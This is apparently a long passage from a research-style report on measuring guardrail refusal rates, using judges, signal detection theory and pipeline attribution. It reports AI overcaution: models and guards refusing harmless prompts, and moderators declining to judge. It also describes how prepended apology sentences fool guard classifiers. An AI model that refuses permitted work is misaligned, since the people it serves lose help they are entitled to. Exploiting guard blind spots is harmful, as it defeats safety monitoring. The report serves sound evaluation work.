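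Measuring refusals and unsafe answers with separate tools is safer. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used WildGuard to count refusals and Llama Guard to count unsafe answers. They trained one version of the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. Judged by Llama Guard alone, the model would have looked nearly perfect.

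### When an apology passes for safety

Guard models that judge answers can treat a refusal as harmless even when it isn't. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, and none of them is labelled "harmful". In GR-Train, another widely used dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals have that label. Dataset builders often get their safe answers from models that refuse and their harmful answers from models without safety training, so answers that apologise and then comply are rare. A guard can do well on such data by treating any apology as a sign of safety.

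Feng and colleagues tested for this by adding one of three refusal sentences to harmful answers, leaving the rest unchanged, and counting how often the guard's verdict switched from harmful to harmless. For WildGuard, at least one of the three switched the verdict on more than a third of the harmful answers, while neutral sentences, such as a fact about Paris, did so on fewer than 1%. For two guards trained on GR-Train, the verdict switched on roughly a fifth and a sixth of answers, compared with about 5% with neutral sentences. For two guards trained on data from Aegis2, whose safe answers include explanations and redirections as well as plain refusals, it switched on only about 5%, hardly more than with neutral sentences. These results fit the training-data explanation but don't prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways.

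This matters for refusal rates because many researchers use WildGuard as their refusal judge. Its refusal label was also easy to change. For about half of the harmful answers, at least one of the three sentences switched the label from compliance to refusal, although all the harmful content was still there. WildGuard would count such an answer as a hit when it is really a miss, which makes H too high. Phrase lists make the same mistake, so agreement between WildGuard and a phrase list is weaker evidence than it seems.

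How much this inflates H depends on how often models apologise and then comply. Fewer than 1% of the 91,090 outputs that Lee and colleagues collected both contained a refusal phrase and were rated unsafe. That could be an undercount, because Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in Llama Guard 3.

### Partial, empty and unreadable outputs

Some outputs fit neither label well, and the tester has to decide how to count them. These decisions can change a refusal rate by several percentage points even when the guardrail stays the same.

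Partial refusals are the hardest to settle. In the XSTest check described above, the annotators disagreed on 49 of 450 answers, many of which asked for clarification or stated a limitation and then helped a little. Counting all 49 as refusals instead of none would raise the overall refusal rate by about 11 points. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, avoid a yes-or-no choice by having three models place each answer on a scale of compliance. If all three disagree, the most restrictive label wins, which pushes the refusal rate up. They found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still helped on the riskiest biology prompts, a pattern that a plain refusal rate can't show. (Whether clarification and safe help deserve categories of their own is a question about what to measure, not about the judge.)

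A fixed rule for mixed answers can classify nearly identical answers differently. The phrase check in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also searches for signs of step-by-step instructions. An answer with two refusal phrases and two of those signs counts as a refusal at 119 words but not at 120.

The same check counts empty outputs as non-refusals. Empty outputs are a particular problem with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. If the model reaches its length limit while it is still thinking, the final answer is empty. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 target prompts, complies with 10 and returns nothing for the other 10:

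| Treatment of empty outputs | H |
|---|---|
| Count as refusals | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Count as non-refusals | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Leave out | 80 of 90, or about 89% |

An empty output gives the user no help, which is an argument for counting it as a refusal. But the model might have complied if the length limit had been higher. It is probably best to report the number of empty outputs separately, so that readers can calculate the refusal rate however they choose to classify them.

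Cut-off answers are also hard to classify, because a model that starts with background information might have gone on to refuse or to comply. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical conversations, kept such answers in its main analysis, then repeated the analysis without them to see whether the headline rates or the order of the models changed. This check takes little extra work.

Finally, the program may be unable to read the verdict of a judge or guard. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, the program first checks the reply for nine refusal phrases, in case the model has declined to give a verdict. If it finds none, it looks for a verdict in a fixed data format. If that is missing too, it searches the text for the words "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order, and takes the first match. A reply such as "I see no reason to refuse this, so allow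 it" would therefore count as "refuse". In one experiment, replies that remain unreadable count leniently, so a low hit rate may partly reflect bad formatting. When the program had no usable replies from one model, it returned zeros, which a reader could easily mistake for a measured rate of 0%.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the tester knows how often the judge is wrong, it is possible to estimate the true refusal rate. Two numbers describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it counts as refusals, and specificity is the share of non-refusals that it counts as non-refusals. The observed rate is then:

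Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers the refusals that the judge catches, and the second covers the answers that it mistakes for refusals. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97:

| True refusal rate | Real refusals counted | Answers miscounted as refusals | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 2.94% | about 4.7% |
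| 5% | 4.5% | 2.85% | about 7.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 0.3% | 81.3% |

This judge more than doubles the measured rate for an FA of 2% and lowers it by almost nine percentage points for an H of 90%, so the guardrail looks worse on both measures. It also makes guardrails look more alike. An FA of 5% is 2.5 times an FA of 2%, but the observed rates differ by a factor of less than 1.6.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model judges:

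True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 4.74% gives (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, which is 2% again. Testers commonly report the raw rate, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which usually come from a small set of human-labelled examples. For low rates, specificity matters most. If it were 0.98 instead of 0.97, the same observed 4.74% would imply a true rate of 3.1%, and if it were 0.96, the true rate would be 0.9%. A change of one percentage point in specificity therefore shifts the estimate by as much as many of the improvements that papers report. Estimating specificity to within a point takes a lot of labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI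 reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different classification task, the specificity of 0.968 comes from 91 correct verdicts out of 94. Two more mistakes would have brought it below 0.95. This judge gets 3.2% of negatives wrong, so when the observed rate is lower than that, the formula gives a negative number and the researchers set the estimate to zero.

The corrected refusal rate is less precise when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The judge in the table has a J of 0.87. If its J were 0.5, the variance would be about three times as large.

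The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on everything it labels, which is doubtful for refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports agreement between the keyword list and WildGuard of 0.73 on the original models and 0.40 on the modified ones (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A judge validated on one model may therefore do much worse on another. Suppose two guardrails both refuse 90% of target prompts, one with a fixed apology and the other with a different explanation each time. If a phrase list has a sensitivity of 0.95 on the first and 0.60 on the second, and a specificity of 0.97 on both, the measured H will be about 86% for the first and 54% for the second. Applying one sensitivity figure to both would leave most of this false gap, so the tester needs human labels for each guardrail, and for the target and non-target sets separately.

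## Which part of the system refused?

In a pipeline with a guard on the prompt, the guard can block the prompt, or it can pass the prompt on and the guarded model can refuse it. The pipeline's refusal rate counts both. An H of 90% could therefore mean that the guard caught nearly everything, or that it caught nothing and the model did all the refusing. The difference may not matter to users, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants to put the same guard in front of a different model, because the company would keep the guard but not the model that may have done the refusing.

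### Splitting the count

Anyone who runs the pipeline can separate the two kinds of refusal using stored outputs, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026). When the guard blocks a prompt, the user gets a fixed message and the guarded model never receives the prompt, so no prompt can count as both a block and a model refusal. The tester counts the outputs that match the fixed message exactly, then runs a refusal judge on the rest. The guard's share of the refusals is:

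Guard share = guard blocks ÷ (guard blocks + model refusals)

The match has to be exact, because a search for similar wording would count some of the model's own apologies as guard refusals. Exact matching also needs no judge, so the judge's errors affect only the count of model refusals.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with WildGuard, which they used to screen prompts rather than to judge refusals. They placed it before two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and ran 100 HarmBench requests on each model in each of three settings. In the first, the inputs never reached the guard in a form it could read. In the second, the guard received the disguised prompts as sent. In the third, the tester gave the guard the plain request behind each disguised prompt, while the model still received the disguised version.

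| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Pipeline's H | Guard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing it could read | 0 | 91 (InternVL3) or 36 (Pixtral) | 91% or 36% | 0% |
| The disguised prompt, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 62–74% | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind it | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 99% |

The third setting can't occur in a real product, because a deployed guard gets only what the user sends. A tester has the plain request because it comes from the benchmark. In the third setting, 1% of prompts got a harmful answer, compared with 25% to 48% when the guard received the prompts as sent. A reader who saw only those figures would probably conclude that the guard had become better at detecting harm.

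The mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other testing programs and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the plain request alongside the text that was sent, without marking which is which. They found no other group's published results that the mistake had inflated, so they describe it as a hazard rather than a common error. Still, researchers who test a guard on disguised prompts should report which text the guard received.

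The first setting shows how a strong model's refusals can hide a guard's failure to block anything. With InternVL3 behind it, WildGuard blocked none of the 100 prompts, yet the pipeline refused 91. A different guard that could read the same inputs blocked 99, and its pipeline refused all 100. The pipelines' refusal rates make the two guards look fairly similar. WildGuard also blocked none of 200 harmless prompts in the unreadable form, although it blocked 91 of them as ordinary text. Its FA was 0% because it couldn't read the prompts.

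These results held up when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment, and two predictions they had registered in advance held on 20 new combinations. The exact percentages apply only to this guard, these two models and these prompts. The method works only for guards that replace the answer with a known message, so it can't attribute a refusal to a component that rewrites the prompt to make the model more cautious. An outside auditor doesn't know the message and would have to guess which part refused from timing and wording.

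When a model runs on its developer's servers, the "model refusals" may include blocks by a filter that the tester can't see. For one kind of prompt, requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 came back empty 82% to 93% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Anthropic's own content filter. They used open-weight models for the experiment above partly to rule out such filtering.

### What changes when the guard is removed

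Zhang and colleagues stress that the share attributes refusals to components and doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented. It also doesn't show how many of the guard's refusals would disappear if the guard were removed, because the guard acts first and gets credit for every prompt that both components would have refused.

Suppose that a tester runs 100 target prompts through a model alone, and then through the same model with a guard in front:

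| | Model alone refuses | Model alone answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Guard passes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The guard blocks 60 prompts and the model refuses another 20, so the pipeline refuses 80 in total. The guard share is 60/80, or 75%. Without the guard, the model refuses 70, so adding the guard raises H by only 10 percentage points, from 70% to 80%. Only 10 of the 80 refusals, or 12.5%, depend on the guard.

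Both figures are correct, but a company deciding whether to pay for the guard needs the second. The first depends on the order of the components. If the guard checked the model's answers instead of the prompts, and caught the same cases, the model would refuse its 70 first and the guard would block the remaining 10. The pipeline would refuse the same prompts, but the guard share would fall from 75% to 12.5%.

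The company could also run the with-and-without comparison by changing the model instead. If it replaced this model with one that never refuses, the pipeline's H would fall from 80% to 60%. The guard's share of refusals would rise to 100%, even though the pipeline had become worse.

Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on plain, undisguised requests, again 100 for each combination:

| Guard and model | Refusals without guard | Refusals with guard | Guard share | Harmful answers, without → with |
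|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, InternVL3 | 96 | 100 | 100% | 5 → 0 |
| WildGuard, Pixtral | 14 | 100 | 100% | 45 → 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, InternVL3 | 96 | 96 | 84% | 5 → 5 |
| Llama Guard 3, Pixtral | 14 | 91 | 89% | 45 → 9 |

WildGuard blocked all 100 requests when placed in front of either model, so it accounted for 100% of the refusals in both pipelines. That was 4 more refusals than InternVL3 made alone and 86 more than Pixtral made alone. Llama Guard 3 accounted for 84% of the refusals when placed in front of InternVL3, but the pipeline refused no more requests than InternVL3 did alone, and the number of harmful answers stayed at 5.

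A guardrail can add refusals without preventing harm. WildGuard's 86 extra refusals on Pixtral removed 45 harmful answers. Most of the other answers it blocked were off-target, evasive or unhelpful, so blocking them raised the refusal rate but prevented little harm.

The share takes almost no work to compute, but the comparison needs a second run on the same prompts with the same settings, preferably at about the same time in case a hosted model changes in between. A test of an open-weight model without its classifiers, as in the Artificial Analysis index, provides only one of the two runs. The same comparison works for FA, and Anthropic's figure of 0.38 percentage points for its Constitutional Classifiers is an example.

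### Jev in front of a small model

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, give enough detail to calculate both answers on a larger set. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a judgement the developer specifies, in this case whether a prompt is harmful. They used it to screen prompts before they reached Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. The target set had 720 prompts: 520 from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest. The non-target set was the 250 safe XSTest prompts.

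| | Model alone | With Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompts refused | 193 of 720 (26.8%) | 703 of 720 (97.6%) |
| – by Jev | | 698 |
| – by the model | 193 | 5 |
| Non-target prompts refused | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| – by Jev | | 24 |
| – by the model | 3 | 3 |

Jev's share of the target refusals is 698/703, or 99%. That matches the highest share in the WildGuard experiment, but here the share is for the prompts as sent. Adding Jev produced 510 more refusals, or 73% of the 703. Jev's other 188 blocks were on prompts that the model had refused without it. On the safe prompts, Jev and the model never refused the same prompt, so all 24 of Jev's blocks were new false alarms.

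This comparison is unusually well controlled because Cognetti and Krishnamachari generated one answer to each prompt and reused it for every configuration, so the model's answers couldn't vary between configurations.

The overlap between guard and model depends on the prompts, and was greater on AdvBench than on the unsafe XSTest prompts. The model alone refused 33% of the AdvBench prompts but only 11% of the XSTest ones. Jev's share was about 98% or higher on both sets, but the refusals it added made up 67% of the total on AdvBench and 88% on XSTest.

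Not all of the 510 extra refusals replaced a harmful answer. A response counted as a refusal if it matched a phrase on a list, and as an answer otherwise. One of the researchers read a random 40 of the 527 answers that the unguarded model gave to target prompts, and found that 34 were harmful and 6 were safe. If that proportion holds for the 510, about 430 of the extra refusals replaced a harmful answer. This estimate is rough because the sample had only 40 answers.

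Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a version with three places where a refusal could happen. Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev then checked the answer, unless the model had refused. The refusals divide as follows:

| | Jev, on the prompt | Model | Jev, on the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
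| Target prompts | 661 | 12 | 7 | 680 of 720 |
| Non-target prompts | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 of 250 |

The check on answers produced 7 of the 680 correct refusals (about 1%) and 6 of the 10 false alarms (60%). It ran last and skipped answers that were already refusals, so without it the pipeline would have answered all 13 of those prompts. The overall totals don't show this poor trade-off. With only the check on prompts, at a threshold of 0.765, the pipeline had the same FA of 4% and answered 4.6% of target prompts, against 5.6% for the three-part version.

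### Moderators that decline to judge

Sometimes the guard itself refuses to classify the content. A general-purpose language model asked to decide whether a post is hateful may return an apology, or nothing, because the post is hateful. The surrounding program then needs a rule for handling the missing verdict. It can treat it as "allow" (failing open) or as "block" (failing closed), and the measured H and FA depend on which rule it uses.

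*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, not the gpt-oss-safeguard versions made for moderation. The benchmark tests more than 20 language models as content moderators. The first task is to name every violation in each of 1,400 texts, and the second is to judge 2,000 texts under four different sets of house rules, such as those for an esports chat or a shopping site. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 58.3% of the first task and on 12.7% to 45.6% of the second, depending on the rules. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 91.9% on the first task and 32.9% to 93.8% on the second.

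These numbers limit how high H can be for a pipeline that fails open. The first task has 980 texts with violations, and gpt-oss-120b gave a verdict on only 584 of the 1,400 texts. If all 584 verdicts had correctly flagged a violation, H would be about 60%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 12% for gpt-oss-20b.

Dong and colleagues attribute the missing verdicts to the models' safety training. That is plausible, but most of the replies without a verdict were empty, which doesn't show why the verdict is missing. The texts alone can't explain the pattern, because the second task uses the same 2,000 texts under all four sets of rules. Something about the instructions or the way the models ran must have mattered too. Dong and colleagues left both models out of the main results and reported the missing verdicts in an appendix. This keeps the main scores comparable, but anyone choosing a moderator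 from those scores won't see the two models with missing verdicts.

Refusals of this kind depend on the task as well as the model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 16 open-weight models label texts while taking on a persona, such as a Muslim or a disabled person. On average, the models refused 14.68% of the time when asked how offensive a text was, 5.64% when asked how polite it was, and 1.37% when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

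Models varied widely around these averages. On offensiveness, the refusal rate ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87.36% for Llama2-13B, and without the two Llama 2 models the mean would have been about 5%. These are older models, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen refused less than their predecessors, but Gemma's rate rose from 0.19% for Gemma-7B to 13.18% for Gemma2-9B.

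The persona caused some of these refusals, since Gemma2-9B almost never refused the offensiveness task without one. Refusals were counted by searching replies for a list of phrases. This also counted replies such as "I am an AI and don't have personal opinions", in which the model declines to play a role and makes no judgement about the text. Someone who needs labels still doesn't get one, but removing the persona may be enough to fix that.

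The genetic-design study *BioFirewall* shows how much the result can depend on how missing verdicts are counted. It asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a verdict on every sequence and allowed all 482 stand-ins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 stand-ins and 136 harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 stand-ins and 24 harmless sequences.

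Here H is the share of toxin stand-ins flagged as hazards, and FA is the same share for harmless sequences. The study reports the first two rows below, and the third follows from its counts:

| Treatment of refusals to judge | Sonnet 5: H | Sonnet 5: FA | Opus 4.8: H | Opus 4.8: FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.4% | 0.0% | 28.1% | 1.5% |
| Counted as "hazard" (fails closed) | 83.2% | 37.6% | 83.0% | 8.0% |
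| Counted as "allow" (fails open) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 1.4% |

Counting refusals as hazards instead of leaving them out multiplies H by about 35 for Sonnet and about 3 for Opus. The first row is the least useful to a deployer because it covers only the sequences the models judged, and a real pipeline must also handle the ones they refused. Sonnet judged only 83 of the 482 toxin stand-ins.

It is less clear whether the second row shows any skill at screening. Opus declined 76% of the toxin stand-ins and only 7% of the harmless sequences, so its refusals do help to distinguish the two. Sonnet's refusals are a much weaker signal, at 83% and 38%. *BioFirewall* treats a refusal as a policy response that happens to correlate with hazard, not as evidence that the model assessed the sequence. At the FA that Opus had when its refusals counted as hazards, a small classifier built for the task caught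 98.8% of the toxin stand-ins, against 83.0% for Opus. The refusals may not have come from the model, since the provider's usage-policy filter had blocked the requests to Opus in an earlier run.

The study therefore records refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately. In a smaller test on 200 of the sequences, the researchers got no response from DeepSeek-v4-flash for 65, which they recorded as missing calls, not refusals. Its H was 78% on the sequences it judged. Counting the missing calls as "allow" lowered H to 54% and FA from 18% to 12%.

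## Does a higher rate mean better judgement or a lower threshold?

Suppose a tester runs two guards on the same prompts, using the same definition of refusal and measuring the same component. Guard A refuses 90% of the target prompts and 10% of the non-target ones. Guard B refuses 95% and 18%. B's higher refusal rate on target prompts (H) may not reflect better judgement, because B also refuses more harmless prompts, and A might produce the same pair of rates if its developer lowered the threshold.

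Signal detection theory can distinguish better judgement from a lower threshold. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, where an operator can get more correct alarms just by sounding the alarm more often. The theory converts the refusal rates on target and non-target prompts into two numbers. Discriminability (d', read "d-prime") measures how well the refusals separate the two kinds of prompt, and the criterion (c) measures the general tendency to refuse.

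### Two overlapping groups of scores

In this theory, target prompts get higher suspicion scores than harmless ones on average, but the scores overlap because some harmless prompts look suspicious and some harmful ones look innocent. In the standard version, each group's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) of the same width.

We can measure scores in units of that width, the standard deviation, and set the average harmless prompt's score to 0. The average target prompt then scores d', and the threshold is some score t. FA is the fraction of harmless prompts that score above t, and H is the fraction of target prompts that score above t.

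To get from rates back to positions, we need the function z. For any share p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. It follows that z(FA) = −t and z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold, or t − d'/2, which works out as:

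c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

When c is 0, the guard misses target prompts exactly as often as it refuses harmless ones. A negative c means a lower threshold and more refusals of both kinds, and a positive c means fewer. For guard B, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(18%) is −0.92, so d' is 1.64 + 0.92 = 2.56 and c is −½ × 0.73, or about −0.36. The table adds an invented guard C, which has B's hit rate and A's false-alarm rate:

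| Guard | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| C | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |

A and B tell the prompts apart equally well, but B refuses more. C tells them apart better than either. Composite scores can obscure this. Balanced accuracy puts A ahead of B, while a weighted mean with three quarters of the weight on H puts B ahead. A's developer could get B's rates just by lowering the threshold.

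The z function also stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Cutting FA by 0.9 points adds only about 0.05 to d' when it falls from 10% to 9.1%, but 0.76 when it falls from 1% to 0.1%. That seems right for guardrails, since the second change removes nine in ten needless refusals.

Developers sometimes move thresholds on purpose. Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they block some benign and low-risk requests so that Anthropic can be more confident of catching the harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that the classifiers would block more benign requests. In signal detection terms, this lowers c, the threshold for blocking, but may not change d', the ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

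The same two kinds of difference appear in other decisions that language models make. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how well models decide when to call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy on one test, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. Their accuracy scores don't show that gemma-2-9b needs a lower threshold for calling the tool and Phi-3.5-mini a higher one.

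### When d' and c mislead

The equal-width assumption is often wrong, and when it is, d' changes with the threshold. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for harmless scores and 2 for target scores, and the averages are 3 apart. At an FA of 10%, H is about 80% and the formula gives a d' of 2.14. If the developer raises the threshold until FA is 1%, H falls to about 63% and d' rises to 2.66, so the guard appears better at telling prompts apart even though only its threshold has changed.

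Something similar may have happened with Jev, the guard that Cognetti and Krishnamachari placed in front of a small model. The pipeline's two rates give a d' of about 3.22 with the threshold at 0.5 and 3.44 with it at 0.765. Chance may explain some of the gap, because the false-alarm rate at the higher threshold comes from only 10 refusals. A wider spread of target scores would produce the same pattern, which is plausible because the target prompts ranged from blunt to subtle demands.

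Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) report a much more extreme case in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested detectors that look for attack prompts in a model's internal computation. Researchers often summarise such a detector with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots H against FA at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random target prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A detector called MTK had an area of 0.942 for one group of 500 attack prompts on the model Llama-2. With bell curves of equal width, that area would imply an H of about 73% at an FA of 5.4%.

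The actual H was 11.4%, but it jumped to 100% when FA rose to 7.6%. The formula would give a d' of 0.4 at the first threshold and more than 4 at the second. All 500 prompts contain the same underlying request, so their scores were probably bunched just below the first threshold. This makes a target set of near-copies a poor basis for calculating d'.

The tester needs pairs of rates from several thresholds to check whether the assumption holds, because a single pair isn't enough. If the two curves are bell-shaped with equal widths, the plot of z(H) against z(FA) is a straight line with a slope of 1.

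The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. A guard that refuses none of 250 safe prompts then gets an FA of 0.5/251, or about 0.2%. With few prompts, this correction limits how high d' can go, however good the guard is.

Both numbers also depend on the prompts. Suppose a guard's threshold is 2, its target prompts average 3, ordinary harmless prompts average 0 and lookalikes average 1.5, all with a standard deviation of 1:

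| Non-target set | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Lookalikes | 84% | 30.9% | 1.5 | −0.25 |

One tester would call this guard permissive and the other would call it strict, although its threshold never moved. Dong and colleagues make the general point that when labels are only yes or no, c is relative to the mix of examples in the benchmark, and different benchmarks share no zero point. They avoid this problem by writing questions about physical situations, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room, where they can use a fixed rule to calculate how strong the case for acting is. Nobody has an equivalent scale for harmful prompts, so it is safest to compare c only between guards tested on the same prompts.

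A low or high c can also have causes other than caution. When Dong and colleagues reversed the wording of their questions so that "No" meant acting, they found that four of 16 models had looked reluctant to act mainly because they preferred the word "No". A guard that chooses between two labels could have a similar preference.

### What system prompts change

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation. Adding "refuse anything unsafe" to it is one of the easiest ways to change a model's refusal rate. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether such instructions improve a model's judgement or just lower its threshold for refusing.

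The study used eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, making 72 prompts in total. A vague prompt named the priority, an explicit one gave conditions for applying it, and the third level added what to do in uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models were tested with every prompt on the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest. Three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost.

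The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it was | .914 | .942 |
| Family of system prompt | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The choice of model strongly affected both d' and c, while system prompts mostly changed c, the criterion. All 13 models had a lower c when prompts put refusing first than when they put answering first, and the average fell from 0.553 to 0.302. For a model with a roughly average d' of 2.4, that drop would raise H from about 74% to 82% and FA from 4.0% to 6.7%. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more, with c falling from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

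Prompts that put answering first gave a slightly higher average d' (2.46) than those that put evidence first (2.25). The direction of such differences varied from model to model, so a developer can't count on a particular kind of prompt to improve discrimination.

The results for the frontier models are much weaker evidence. Gupta and Tanwisuth estimate a d' of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but the prompt set is so small that a single prompt can change the estimate a lot. In one version, with 20 safe and 8 unsafe requests, a model that got every request right in a single run would have a d' of 3.57 after the correction for extreme rates. Missing one unsafe request would lower it to 2.95. The published estimates pool many runs, which averages out some of this noise, but all the runs use the same few requests. The main finding doesn't depend on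 the ranking of these models. It also held for the ten open-weight models alone, and when all 13 models were compared on the same 28 requests.

The refusal judge is another weak point, because it was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and read only the answer. In a check on 105 answers from the frontier models, the final labels matched one human rater's on 72. A reply that declined a request but offered a concrete safe alternative counted as a non-refusal, which would lower H for a model that declined helpfully. So d' here measures how well refusals separate the two sets, which isn't quite the same as how well the model recognises harm.

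Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 5 with and without claude.ai's standing instructions supports the same conclusion. The instructions raised both rates. If we treat the share of harmful requests handled harmlessly as H, which is only roughly right, c falls from 0.34 to −0.12, while d' rises only from 4.35 to 4.57. Most of the change is a lower threshold, with perhaps slightly better discrimination.

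### Do safer models have to over-refuse?

A well-known result from 2024 seemed to show that models that refuse more toxic prompts also refuse more safe ones. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on their hard subset of safe prompts and their 600 toxic prompts, then ranked the models by refusal rate on each set. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They concluded that most models simply achieved safety through over-refusal.

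Different thresholds could produce that correlation without any difference in judgement. Here are five imaginary models that all have a d' of 2:

| c | H | FA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| −1.0 | 98% | 50% |

The Spearman correlation between the last two columns is 1. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same pattern. The March 2023 version refused 57% of the hard safe prompts and the January 2024 version only 13%, but the refusal rate on toxic prompts had also fallen, to 62%. A system prompt that asked models to be both helpful and safe raised both rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 35 percentage points on the toxic prompts and about 55 on the safe ones.

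If the models differed only in d', the correlation would be negative, because a better model would refuse more target prompts and fewer harmless ones. Real models differ in both d' and threshold, so the correlation depends on which models and prompts the tester picks. This may be why *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation among its 21 models. A correlation across models is also weak evidence of what would happen if a developer improved one of them.

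Safety and over-refusal were still linked in September 2026. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful and harmless prompts for *SSP-Bench* and concluded that models still behave as if there were a single axis from refusing to complying. For the 14 models in their main results, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal works out at about 0.78.

But a single axis doesn't fully describe how models differ. GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 refused almost the same share of the harmless prompts, 3.9% and 3.2%, but refused or safely answered 68.0% and 93.2% of the harmful ones. Claude refused slightly fewer harmless prompts, so a lower threshold can't explain that gap, and the two models must differ in how well they separate these harmful and harmless prompts.

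### Comparing guards at the same non-target rate

The comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 works because their false-alarm rates happen to be close. A tester who can adjust the thresholds can match the rates deliberately by running the guards on the same harmless prompts and setting each threshold so that every guard refuses the same share. The tester can then compare H without making any assumption about bell curves.

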